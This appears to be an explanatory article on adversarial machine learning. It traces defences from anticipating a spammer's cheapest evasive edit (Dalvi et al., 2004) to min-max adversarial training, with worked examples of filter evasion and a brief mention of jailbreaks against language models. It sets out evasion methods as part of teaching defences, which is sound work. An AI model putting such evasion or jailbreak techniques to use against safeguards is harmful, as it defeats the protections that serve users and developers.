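# From anticipating the attacker's best response to min-max adversarial training

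## Games between a classifier and an attacker: the terms needed

Adversarial machine learning is the study of models whose inputs come partly from people who want the models to fail. The oldest well-studied example is the email spam filter. A spammer can find out or guess which messages a filter blocks and write the next one accordingly. Similar contests occur in malware detection, credit card fraud and image recognition. More recently, they have arisen with language models, as developers train the models to refuse harmful requests and some users try to get around that training.

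One way to defend a model against such opponents is to work out during training how the party that changes the inputs (the attacker) would react to it. The party that trains the model (the defender) then fits it to those reactions as well as to the inputs already collected. Researchers did this for a spam filter in 2004, for neural networks in the following decade and for language models after that. Comparing the three requires a few terms from machine learning and game theory.

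### A message that gains two words

Vakanski (2023), in *AML in Cybersecurity*, borrows an example from Daniel Lowd, who has worked on attacks against spam filters. An email reads "Cheap mortgage now!!!". The filter assigns each word a weight and blocks the message if the weights add up to more than 1.0. The attacker appends the town name Eugene, Oregon, and the message gets through until the defender changes the weights.

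| | First filter, original message | First filter, edited message | Reweighted filter, edited message |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| mortgage | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Eugene | – | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Oregon | – | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Outcome | blocked | delivered | blocked |

The filter is a *classifier*, a rule that assigns each input to one of several classes, here spam and legitimate mail. The rule uses properties of the input called *features*, here whether a given word occurs. The sum is called the *score*, and the decision changes at a value called the *threshold*. A lower threshold blocks more spam but also causes more false alarms, which are legitimate messages that the filter blocks, so the defender has to trade missed spam against false alarms.

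In practice the weights come from mail that people have already labelled. The naive Bayes filter, a popular type in the early 2000s, treats words as independent of one another within each class and gives word $i$ the weight

$$\log \frac{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{legitimate})}.$$

A word twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam therefore contributes $-\log 2$, or about −0.69.

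A spam message can get past a filter by accident if it contains innocent words. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a filter that combined the spam probabilities of the fifteen words that best indicated whether a message was spam, and blocked the message if the result was above 0.9. One spam got through because it contained "perl", "python" and "morris", which were common in Graham's ordinary mail because he specialised in programming languages and had a friend called Morris. Graham thought spammers would struggle to do this on purpose, since their messages would have to be indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail.

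In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of filter on half a million labelled Hotmail messages and calculated from the weights how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. An attacker who picked words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam needed fewer than 150, given the right collection of English text to pick from. An attacker who could send test messages to the filter needed 30. Adding random dictionary words backfired, probably because so much spam already contained them. Lowd and Meek's filters served all users alike, however, whereas Graham wanted a separate filter for each user, trained on that user's own mail, so the experiment does not settle how well his version would have resisted these attacks.

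### Loss, gradient and the time of the attack

To choose weights, the defender needs a *loss*, a number that grows with how wrong the classifier is on an example. Training means searching for weights that make the average loss small. For a spam message with score $s$ and threshold $t$, a common choice is $\log(1 + e^{-(s-t)})$. Under the first filter, the original mortgage message scores 1.5 above the threshold and has a loss of about 0.20, while the edited one scores 0.5 below it and has a loss of about 0.97.

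The *gradient* of the loss is the list of rates at which the loss changes when each weight or input feature changes slightly. The defender uses it to shift the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The attacker, who cannot change the weights, uses it to shift the input in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker hardly needs calculus against the mortgage filter, because adding a word changes the score by that word's weight, whatever else the message contains. In a neural network, the effect of changing one feature depends on all the others, so the attacker has to compute the gradient afresh for each input and again after each step.

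*Training time* is the period in which the defender fits the weights to labelled examples, and *test time* is the period afterwards, when the finished classifier receives new messages. Adding "Eugene Oregon" is a test-time attack, which researchers call *evasion*. An attacker can also interfere at training time, for instance by sending spam stuffed with ordinary words so that a filter that later learns from it begins to block legitimate mail. This is called *poisoning* and is a separate subject. The 2004 filter and similar methods defend against evasion.

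### Why an attacker differs from drift

Learning methods ordinarily assume that test data follow the same distribution as training data. Time alone can break this assumption. People write about different products and events each year, so a filter trained on old mail slowly gets worse at sorting new mail. Engineers call this *concept drift* and usually respond by retraining on recent messages.

An attacker also breaks the assumption, by changing the data in response to the classifier. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recounts that around 2005 spammers began to put their sales text inside attached pictures, where filters that read text could not find it. Filter makers added software that extracts text from images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise. Ordinary changes in correspondence would not have produced such messages. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos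 and colleagues, 2004), the work behind the 2004 spam filter, says that methods for drift do not suffice because they allow the data to change over time, but not as "a function of the classifier itself".

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, such as the weights and threshold of a spam filter. Under pure drift, the data at time $t$ follow a distribution $P_t$ that does not depend on the model in use. When the data react to the model, they follow a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which changes whenever the defender deploys a different $\theta$. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) called learning under $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ "performative prediction" in their paper of the same name.

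Such reactions need not be hostile. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car navigation system that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route jams. The drivers don't want the prediction to fail, whereas a spammer picks an edit in order to make the filter fail. Attacks are therefore a special case of performative prediction in which someone chooses the reaction to exploit the model's weaknesses.

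A real mailbox contains both sorts of change. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the mixture as

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = \alpha_t P_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta),$$

where $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the data that takes no notice of the model. They then ask when plain retraining keeps up. For well-behaved losses it does so if the outside part moves slowly and if

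$$\epsilon < \frac{\mu}{(1-\alpha_{\min})\,\beta}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ bounds how far the reacting data shift per unit of change in $\theta$, $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, $\beta$ measures how strongly the gradient of the loss depends on the data, and $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest value that $\alpha_t$ takes. The condition limits how much the data can shift when $\theta$ changes, and an attacker may well exceed that limit. If a small reweighting makes one list of innocent words useless, the attacker can switch to an entirely different list, so a slight change in $\theta$ produces a large change in the mail.

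In preliminary tests, Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was effective against added words. But a defender who only retrains is always fitting the model to the previous attack.

### Players, moves and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Here the defender chooses a classifier, and the attacker chooses how to change messages.

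A player's *best response* is the action that serves that player best, given what the other player has done. Suppose "Eugene" and "Oregon" are the most innocent words the attacker knows. Adding both is then a best response to the first mortgage filter. Adding only one leaves the score at 1.5, which is still over the threshold, and adding a third word would be wasted effort.

In a *zero-sum game* one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as it would be if a spammer's only aim were to increase the mail provider's error count. Games without this property are *general-sum*. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, give an example in which a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details and the provider wants to catch most spam while blocking almost no legitimate mail. These aims conflict but are not exact opposites, because when the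 filter blocks a legitimate message, the provider loses and the fraudster gains nothing.

A *minimax* strategy is the choice whose worst outcome is the least bad. A defender using it might calculate how much spam each candidate filter would let through under the most damaging ten-word addition, then install the filter that lets through the least. This is sound in a zero-sum game, because the attacker's best attack is also the one that hurts the defender most. In a general-sum game it can mean preparing for attacks that the attacker has no reason to make, and Brückner and Scheffer warn that it is often too pessimistic.

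A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. A filter and a spam template would form one if the attacker could not gain by rewording the template against that filter, and the defender could not gain by reweighting the filter against that template. The first two stages of the mortgage example are not equilibria, because the attacker can gain by adding words at the first stage and the defender can gain by changing weights at the second.

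In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a move first, and a follower sees it and responds. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described this kind of game in 1934 for firms deciding how much to produce. A mail provider is the leader when it installs a filter that spammers can then probe from their own accounts.

The order of play affects what the defender should aim for. If retraining converges, it converges to a model that is already the best one for the data it provokes. Kehrenberg and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. It resembles a Nash equilibrium in that the defender has no reason to change the model while the data stays the same. A Stackelberg leader looks for the model with the lowest loss after the data has changed in response to it, which they call performatively optimal. By definition, this model does at least as well as any stable model, but it is usually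 much harder to find because the defender has to know how the data would change in response to models that nobody has deployed.

This search has two levels. The defender chooses the model that will do best after the attacker has responded to it with the input that suits the attacker best. The attacker's problem sits inside the defender's, and in principle the defender has to solve it again for every candidate model. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation. Brückner and Scheffer point out that even its simplest version, with every objective and constraint linear, is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all cases in reasonable time as they grow. If the game is zero-sum, the attacker chooses the input that raises the defender's loss most, and the whole problem becomes a min-max problem, the form in which neural network researchers took it up.

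### From spam filters to language models

Papers on neural networks often date the study of such attacks from 2014. Biggio and Roli object that the field was by then ten years old, and the main dates bear them out:

- **2003 to 2012, worst-case linear classifiers.** In 2003 El Ghaoui and colleagues trained a classifier on the assumption that each example might lie anywhere in a box around its recorded value. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, list successors from 2006 onward that guard against deleted or transformed features. Their own work, from 2009 to 2012, gave the attacker a separate goal.
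- **From 2004, spam filters.** Dalvi and colleagues built a filter that expects the spammer's optimal edit, and Lowd and Meek measured what added words could do.
- **From 2013, neural networks.** Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade neural networks and other nonlinear classifiers, which some researchers had hoped would be harder to fool. Szegedy and colleagues found independently that changes too small to see could make a network mislabel a photograph. Training against such changes followed, and took its min-max form in 2017.
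- **From 2022, language models.** Chatbots came into wide public use, and with them the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Developers began to train on such inputs too.

Biggio and Roli describe the 2004 method as "not very different" from *adversarial training*, the practice of training a network on inputs that an attack has changed to defeat its current version. Both share the two-level pattern. But in the 2004 method, the attacker weighed a penalty for every edit against a payoff, and the defender computed that attacker's best response and assigned an explicit penalty to each kind of error. Which of these parts remain when the classifier is a neural network, or when the input is a request to a chatbot?

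## Predicting the spammer's cheapest successful edit

Dalvi and colleagues propose a method for protecting naive Bayes spam filters. The defender first trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter on untampered mail. For each spam message this filter would block, the defender then works out the cheapest change that would get it through, and whether the attacker would find that change worth making. Finally, the defender builds a new filter, which they call adversary-aware, that treats every incoming message as possibly the result of such a change.

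So each side makes one move. Dalvi and colleagues did not look for an equilibrium, because there are far too many possible classifiers. With $n$ yes-or-no features, there are $2^n$ possible messages and $2^{2^n}$ ways of sorting them into two classes.

### What each side gains and pays

Let $+$ stand for spam and $-$ for legitimate mail. The attacker replaces a message $x$ with $A(x)$, and the filter assigns it the class $C(A(x))$. The attacker cannot touch other people's mail, so $A(x) = x$ for every legitimate message. The attacker's expected payoff is

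$$U_A=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\big[u_A(C(A(x)),y)-W(x,A(x))\big],$$

where $u_A(\hat y,y)$ is what the attacker gets when the filter puts a message of true class $y$ into class $\hat y$. $W(x,x')$ is the cost of turning $x$ into $x'$, which is the sum of the costs of the individual feature changes. The defender's expected payoff has the same shape:

$$U_D=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\Big[u_D(C(A(x)),y)-\sum_i V_i\Big].$$

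Here $V_i$ is the cost of measuring feature $i$, summed over the features that the filter uses. In counter-terrorism, one of the other applications that Dalvi and colleagues had in mind, finding out a single fact about a person can take staff and expensive equipment. Checking whether a word occurs in an email costs next to nothing, so their experiments leave this part of the model untested. They used these payoffs:

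| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Spam delivered | 20 | −1 |
| Spam blocked | 0 | 1 |
| Legitimate message delivered | 0 | 1 |
| Legitimate message blocked | 0 | −10, −100 or −1,000 |

The game is general-sum because of these payoffs and because the effort of editing is a loss to the attacker but no gain to the defender. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) mistakenly list it among the zero-sum games in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*.

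### From payoffs to a gap

The defender should block a message whenever blocking has the higher expected payoff. Rearranged, that condition is

$$\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)}>\frac{u_D(-,-)-u_D(+,-)}{u_D(+,+)-u_D(-,+)}.$$

If the penalty for a false alarm is 10, the right-hand side is $(1+10)/(1+1)=5.5$, so the filter blocks only messages it rates at least 85% likely to be spam. Penalties of 100 and 1,000 raise the right-hand side to 50.5 and 500.5.

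How much worse it is to block a legitimate message than to miss a spam depends on what the mail system does with blocked messages. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues treated it as 999 times worse if the system deletes blocked messages. They considered 9 times reasonable if the system returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address.

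Naive Bayes computes the left-hand side as a sum of logarithms:

$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(x_i\mid +)}{P(x_i\mid -)}.$$

The terms on the far right are the word weights from the mortgage example, and the term before them accounts for how common spam is overall. The sum of these terms is the message's log-odds. The *gap* of a message is its log-odds minus the logarithm of the threshold, and the filter blocks the message if the gap is positive. For example, if the threshold is 5.5 and the gap is 3.0, the log-odds are about 4.7, since $\log 5.5$ is about 1.7. The filter's estimated odds that the message is spam are then about 110 to 1.

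### The cheapest edit as a knapsack problem

Because the log-odds are a sum with one term per feature, changing feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ lowers them by a fixed amount $\Delta_{i,x_i'}$, whatever else the attacker changes. The attacker wants the cheapest set of changes whose combined effect covers the gap. Let $\delta_{i,x_i'}$ be 1 if the attacker makes the change and 0 otherwise. The problem is then

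$$\min_\delta\sum_{i,x_i'}W_i(x_i,x_i')\,\delta_{i,x_i'}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i,x_i'}\Delta_{i,x_i'}\,\delta_{i,x_i'}\ge\text{gap}(x),\qquad\sum_{x_i'}\delta_{i,x_i'}\le1 .$$

The last condition prevents the attacker from giving one feature two values at once. Dalvi and colleagues call the edit that solves this problem the "minimum cost camouflage" of $x$.

For the message with the gap of 3.0, suppose the attacker knows four innocent words that lower the log-odds by 1.6, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and that adding each word has a cost of 1. The best two words lower the log-odds by only 2.8, so the attacker needs three. The best three lower the log-odds by 3.7, to 1.0, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. The filter still rates the message as more likely spam than not, but delivers it because the defender set the threshold high to avoid false alarms.

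When all words cost the same, the attacker can find the cheapest edit by adding words in order of effect until the gap closes. When costs differ, this method can miss the cheapest edit. Suppose that each letter costs 1 and the four words have 7, 4, 3 and 2 letters. Adding words in order of effect still selects the first three, at a cost of 14, and so does adding them in order of effect per letter. But the first, second and fourth words together take off 3.2, which is enough, and cost only 13.

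With unequal costs the attacker faces a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone has to choose items with different weights and values. The usual version asks for the most value under a weight limit, whereas the attacker needs a certain value at the least weight. The problem is NP-hard, but there is a practical way to solve it if one rounds the log-odds to whole units. Let $F(i,w)$ be the lowest cost of reducing the log-odds by $w$ units using only the first $i$ features. Then

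$$F(i,w)=\min_{x_i'}\big[F(i-1,\,w-\Delta_{i,x_i'})+W_i(x_i,x_i')\big],$$

with $F(i,w)=0$ once $w$ is zero or less, and $F(0,w)=\infty$ if some of the gap is left when the features run out. Leaving feature $i$ alone is one of the options, with no effect and no cost.

In units of 0.1, the example has a gap of 30 and words worth 16, 12, 9 and 4. If the attacker skips the fourth word, the remaining cost is $F(3,30)=14$, since reaching 30 takes all three other words. If the attacker adds it at a cost of 2, the remaining cost is $F(3,26)=11$, since the first two words reach 28. Adding it is better, for a total cost of $11+2=13$. Dynamic programming stores each value of $F$ so that the program solves each subproblem only once. The running time grows roughly with the size of the gap in units times the number of possible feature values, so smaller units give a more precise answer but take longer.

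The attacker still has to decide whether the edit is worth its cost. Getting a spam message through is worth $\Delta U_A=u_A(-,+)-u_A(+,+)$, and the attacker's rule is

$$A(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the minimum-cost edit of }x & \text{if the filter blocks }x\text{ and the edit costs less than }\Delta U_A,\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If each word costs 1, the edit in the example costs 3. An attacker who gains 20 from a delivered message makes the edit and nets 17. An attacker who gains 2 would lose 1 by editing, so they send the message unchanged and the filter blocks it. The rule also lets the defender skip many calculations. If every word costs 1 and none reduces the gap by more than 1.6, an attacker who gains 20 cannot profitably disguise any message with a gap above 32.

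The dynamic programme depends on the additive form of naive Bayes, but the minimum-cost edit can be defined for any classifier. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) computed it for four kinds of phishing-website detector in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*. Each site had 30 features, such as the form of its links or the age of its domain, and each could look suspicious, neutral or legitimate. Changes that the attacker could make within a day had a cost of 1, and those that take weeks, such as building up traffic, had a cost of 4. Their program examined altered versions of a site in order of increasing total cost and stopped at the first that the model accepted.

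The four models correctly classified between 92.7% and 96.5% of unaltered test sites, but the median cost of evasion was 2 for each, and most edits changed the same few low-cost features. Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the cost of changing features, not on the model's complexity. However, they trained all four models on unaltered sites, so they did not measure how much anticipating the edits would help.

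### Allowing for edits that may have happened

The attacker's edits change only one of the quantities that naive Bayes uses. The overall share of spam stays the same, and so does the probability of each message among legitimate mail. What changes is the probability of receiving a given message $x'$ from a spammer, because some other spam now arrives in the form of $x'$. Dalvi and colleagues therefore replace $P(x'\mid+)$ with

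$$P_A(x'\mid+)=\sum_{x\neq x',\;A(x)=x'}P(x\mid+)\;+\;I(x')\,P(x'\mid+).$$

The sum covers all the spam that the attacker would have edited into $x'$. The factor $I(x')$ is 1 if a spammer whose original message was $x'$ would have sent it unchanged, either because the plain filter delivers it anyway or because disguising it costs too much. Otherwise $I(x')$ is 0. The defender then compares the new odds with the same threshold as before. (The pseudocode in the paper contains a slip at this point: it has the payoff for missed spam where the payoff for a false alarm belongs. The paper's general formula for expected payoffs is correct.)

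Suppose that spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and that a message has probability 0.01 among legitimate mail and 0.001 among unedited spam. The plain filter computes odds of spam of 0.1 and delivers the message. Now suppose that spam with a total probability of 0.02 would be edited into this message. The odds become $(0.02+0.001)/0.01=2.1$, so the message is more likely spam than not. The aware filter still delivers it if a false alarm carries a penalty of 10, because 2.1 is below the threshold of 5.5. If a false alarm were only as bad as a missed spam, the threshold would be 1 and the filter would block the message.

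The sum is hard to compute directly because it ranges over every possible spam message. Dalvi and colleagues narrow it down by noting that an optimal attacker never makes an unnecessary change. If the attacker has edited a message into $x'$, undoing any one of the changes must push it back over the threshold. In the example with equal costs, the edited message ends up 0.7 below the threshold. Removing the word worth 0.9 would put it 0.2 above, so the attacker may well have added that word. If the message also contains a word worth 0.5, the attacker cannot have added it, because the message would have passed without it.

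They also prove that if $x'$ is the cheapest successful edit of a spam message, it is also the cheapest for every version with only some of the changes made. Otherwise the attacker could make those changes first and then switch to the cheaper edit, lowering the total cost. The defender can therefore test single changes first and consider only combinations of those that pass. In the experiments, it was enough to add up the single changes and ignore the combinations. This underestimates the amount of edited spam, so any resulting mistakes are missed spam, not false alarms.

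### Five assumptions

The method rests on five assumptions, which Dalvi and colleagues set out in this order:

1. Both sides know everything relevant about each other: the payoffs, the costs and the naive Bayes model that the defender has trained.
2. The attacker believes that the filter takes no account of attackers, and so plans against plain naive Bayes.
3. The defender believes that the attacker makes the optimal edit, exactly as calculated.
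4. Nobody has tampered with the training data.
5. Going from one feature value to another by way of a third is never cheaper than going directly.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the filter "unrealistic" and asked how closely an attacker could approach the smallest successful edit by sending test messages. Their attacker starts with a spam message that the filter blocks and a legitimate message that it delivers, and treats the legitimate message as a heavily edited version of the spam. The attacker then undoes edits one at a time, or replaces two edits with one, and keeps each step if the message still gets through. For filters like naive Bayes, when every word change counts equally, Lowd and Meek proved that this method makes at most twice as many changes as necessary. In their tests, the number of changes was usually within 17% of the minimum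 and never more than 50% above it.

Against naive Bayes, the attacker needed a median of 261,000 test messages when choosing from a dictionary of 23,000 words, and 25,000 when choosing from a list of 1,000 common words. These medians exclude the 16% of runs in which the attacker could not find a starting point. An attacker without inside knowledge can find nearly the same edit, as long as the mail provider does not notice the probing.

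It is harder for the defender to learn about the attacker, since spammers keep their profits private. In *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019) use probability distributions for the attacker's payoffs and beliefs instead of assuming they are known. They simulate many possible attackers and weight each possible edit by how often the simulated attackers choose it. They compared this method with a filter that assumes exact knowledge, on 4,601 emails to which the attacker could add one word. The two did about equally well when the attacker behaved almost as assumed. As the researchers moved the attacker's estimate of the risk of detection away from the assumed value, the filter that assumes exact knowledge became less accurate, while theirs stayed above 87% accuracy.

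Researchers in strategic classification, the study of people who change their features to get a favourable decision such as a loan, have criticised the assumption of an optimal attacker. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) describes an error called over-defence. A classifier built on the assumption that everyone just below the bar will improve their features sets a higher bar to compensate. If some do not, perhaps because they underestimate their chances, the higher bar shuts out people who deserved to pass. A spam filter makes the corresponding error when it blocks a legitimate message because the message looks like the result of an edit that few spammers make.

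There may also be more than one optimal edit. In the example with equal costs, the attacker could replace the word worth 0.9 with the one worth 0.4 and still clear the gap with three words. The defender then has to know which of the two messages to expect. Benfield and colleagues allow for several equally good attacks and have the defender prepare for the most damaging one. On spam and fake reviews, their classifier predicted later data better than the Stackelberg method of Brückner and Scheffer, which assumes there is only one optimal attack. They did not test it against the 2004 filter.

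Dalvi and colleagues say the fifth assumption holds in all their experiments, but it is doubtful for synonyms. "Tawdry" and "inexpensive" are both synonyms of "cheap" but not of each other, so an attacker who may replace a word only with a listed synonym needs two steps to get from one to the other. The proof about half-finished edits would then not apply.

### Results on a linguistics mailing list

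The main test used Ling-Spam, a public collection of email. Androutsopoulos and colleagues had assembled it from 2,412 messages to a mailing list for linguists and 481 spam messages that one of them had received. They mixed the two sources because publishing a real person's mailbox would violate that person's privacy. The legitimate messages are more alike in topic than most people's mail, although they include job postings, software announcements and some angry replies.

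Dalvi and colleagues split the collection into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. They ran three scenarios that differed in which edits the attacker could make and what those edits cost. In "add words" the attacker could add any words at a cost of 1 each. In "add length" each added character cost 0.1. In "synonym" the attacker could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at a cost of 1 per replacement. Since a delivered spam was worth 20, the attacker could change about 20 words or add about 200 characters. Each cell below gives missed spam first and false alarms second.

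| Filter and attack | False alarm costs 10 | Costs 100 | Costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no attack | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Plain, add words | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Aware, add words | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Plain, add length | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Aware, add length | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Plain, synonym | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
| Aware, synonym | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

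When the attacker added words, every spam message got past the plain filter. The aware filter missed 93, about as many as the 94 that the plain filter had missed before the attack. This is probably because the attacker has no reason to edit spam that already gets through, so those messages get through again unchanged, while the aware filter catches nearly all the edited ones. Synonyms worked less well for the attacker, but the aware filter also recovered less, missing 164 messages where the plain filter missed 408.

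Naveiro and colleagues repeated the experiment on Ling-Spam with a weaker attack that added at most two words. Plain naive Bayes again missed all the spam, while their own filter missed 5.7% of it.

The factor $I(x')$ explains why an attack can reduce false alarms. Suppose the plain filter would block a legitimate message that a spammer could have disguised easily. A spammer would have disguised it, so its arrival undisguised is evidence that it is legitimate. On Ling-Spam this effect amounts to one or two messages out of 2,412. Naveiro and colleagues also found almost no change there, with false alarms falling from 4.0% to 3.9%, but on a collection of emails from the company Enron, false alarms fell from 28.3% to 13.2%.

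Those one or two messages still have a large effect on the payoffs that Dalvi and colleagues report. When a false alarm is weighted at 10, the counts in the table imply an average payoff per message of 0.93 for the plain filter before the attack, 0.66 for the plain filter after words are added, and 0.94 for the aware filter on attacked mail. At a weight of 1,000, the same three figures are 0.54, 0.32 and 0.89. The aware filter then scores much higher on attacked mail than the plain filter does on clean mail, but nearly all of the difference comes from one linguist's message. Androutsopoulos and colleagues had found the same problem in the same data. When they weighted a false alarm at 999, wrongly blocking one message was enough to make their filter worse than no filter.

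Dalvi and colleagues repeated the test on a second collection, with 789 spam messages and 642 announcements of conferences and jobs. More of this mail was spam, so the attack did more damage and pushed the plain filter's average payoff below zero. To imitate ordinary drift, they also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on the second collection. The results were only slightly worse, but the change of topic was fairly mild, since the linguists' list also carried job postings.

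### An attacker who knows about the new filter

In all these tests, the attacker plans against plain naive Bayes, as the second assumption requires, and the aware filter then classifies the resulting messages. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, identify this as the main simplification in the 2004 model. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, describe the model as "the first two steps of best response dynamics", in which each side keeps replying to the other's latest move. The single-round experiments don't include the third step, in which the attacker would reply to the aware filter.

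The formula for $P_A$ suggests that the attacker could get past the aware filter without editing the message at all. In the earlier example, the message has a gap of 3.0 and the attacker gains 20. The aware filter assumes that this attacker would never send the message unedited, so $I(x')=0$. It also assumes that no other spam is turned into this message, because attackers edit messages only into ones that the plain filter delivers. The unedited message therefore gets a spam probability of zero, and the aware filter lets it through. An attacker who knew this could send the original and skip the three-word edit. Such messages never came up in the tests, because the simulated attacker always disguised them.

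The defender could fix this weakness by also blocking everything the plain filter blocks, but that would bring back the plain filter's false alarms. The attacker could then respond by adding more words than necessary. Suppose the attacker uses all four words from the example and a fifth worth 0.6. The message is now 1.7 below the threshold, and it would stay below if any one of the added words were removed. If the same is true of the original words, the aware filter finds no spam that an optimal attacker would have edited into this message. It then scores the message as plain naive Bayes would, and delivers it. The five words cost the attacker 5, and the delivered message brings a gain of 20.

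Dalvi and colleagues also ran a version with many rounds, but the attacker still treats the filter as naive Bayes. Later work on strategic classification instead assumes that people see the finished classifier before they change anything. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) follows this standard formulation. The defender therefore faces the full two-level problem, and cannot calculate the edits once against an old filter and then build a new one around them.

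## Training against the worst edit in a permitted set

To predict the spammer's edit, the 2004 defender had to know what the spammer stood to gain and what each change would cost. Another line of work dispenses with both. For each training message $x$ the defender draws up a *permitted set* $S(x)$, which contains every changed version that the defender assumes an attacker could produce. The defender then looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

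$$\sum_i \max_{x'\in S(x_i)} \ell(w;x',y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the defender's loss and $y_i$ is the true class of message $i$. For each message, the maximum picks out the version on which the weights do worst.

Min-max adversarial training changes the two-level problem in two ways. A permitted set replaces the attacker's edit costs, so the attacker can make any edit inside the set at no cost and no edit outside it. The attacker also maximizes the defender's loss instead of its own payoff, which makes the game zero-sum.

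In the earlier example, a spammer with four innocent words to choose from stopped after adding three, because the message then got through. In min-max training, an attacker who may add up to four words wants only to raise the loss, and so adds all four. Training on the worst case therefore covers the over-edited messages that could slip past the 2004 filter. The defender also recomputes the maximum for every candidate $w$, so the finished classifier has to withstand the best reply to itself, whereas the 2004 filter had to withstand only replies to its predecessor.

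### From Wald's rule to boxes around the data

The defender follows a minimax strategy, an idea that Abraham Wald brought into statistics. In *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, Wald (1945) applied it to the *risk* of a decision rule, meaning its expected loss, which depends on facts the decision maker does not know. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, he had already defined minimax rules in a 1939 paper.

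Suppose filter A misses 5% of spam if spammers leave their messages alone and 90% if they add innocent words, while filter B misses 15% and 20% in the same two cases. Wald's rule selects B because its worst case is better. A defender who thought there was a 1% chance of added words would expect A to miss about 6% of spam and B about 15%, and would install A. Wald's rule ignores that probability, which is an advantage when the probability is unknown but wastes useful information when it is known.

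In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) considered the worst case over whole distributions. They assumed that the defender knows only the mean of each class and how its features vary together, and minimised the highest probability of error across all distributions with those properties. The 2003 classifier of El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis instead used the worst case within a box around each example.

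With a linear classifier, it is easy to find the worst point in such a box. Let $y$ be $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail, and let the classifier block a message when $w\cdot x=\sum_j w_jx_j$ is positive. (A constant extra feature can take care of the threshold.) The *margin* $y\,w\cdot x$ is then positive when the classifier is right. If feature $j$ can be off by up to $\rho_j$ in either direction, the worst case moves every feature to whichever end of its interval hurts, and the margin falls by

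$$\sum_j \rho_j\,|w_j|.$$

If all the intervals are equally wide, only the total size of the weights matters. Weights of 4 and 0 lose as much as weights of 2 and 2, so an attacker who can shift every feature slightly gives the defender no reason to spread weight over more of them. The defender does have a reason to spread weight if the attacker can alter only a few features but can wipe those out completely.

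### Deleting the most useful features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, considered an attacker who can set $K$ features of each example to zero. They were thinking of spammers who remove incriminating words, but also of dead camera pixels and of topical words such as "hurricane" that indicate spam for one season and then stop appearing in it.

They started from the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that balances small weights against the *hinge loss*

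$$[\,1-y\,w\cdot x\,]_+,$$

where $[a]_+$ equals $a$ if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero only if the margin is at least 1, so a message that the classifier gets right by a narrow margin still incurs some loss.

The margin is a sum of contributions $c_j=y\,w_jx_j$, one per feature, and deleting a feature removes its contribution. The most damaging choice is therefore to delete the $K$ features with the largest contributions. Writing $s$ for the sum of those $K$ contributions, the worst-case loss is

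$$\Big[\,1-\sum_j c_j+s\,\Big]_+ .$$

The following two messages have four features each, and the attacker may delete one.

| | Contributions | Margin | Margin after the worst deletion | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second message | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0 |

An ordinary SVM treats the two the same, since both have a margin of 1.6 and no loss. Under deletion, the first message incurs a loss because more than half of its margin comes from one feature. If the attacker can delete three features, the first message's margin falls to −0.2 and it is misclassified, while the second keeps a margin of 0.2 and is still classified correctly. To reduce the worst-case loss, the defender has to spread weight across many features instead of concentrating it on a few.

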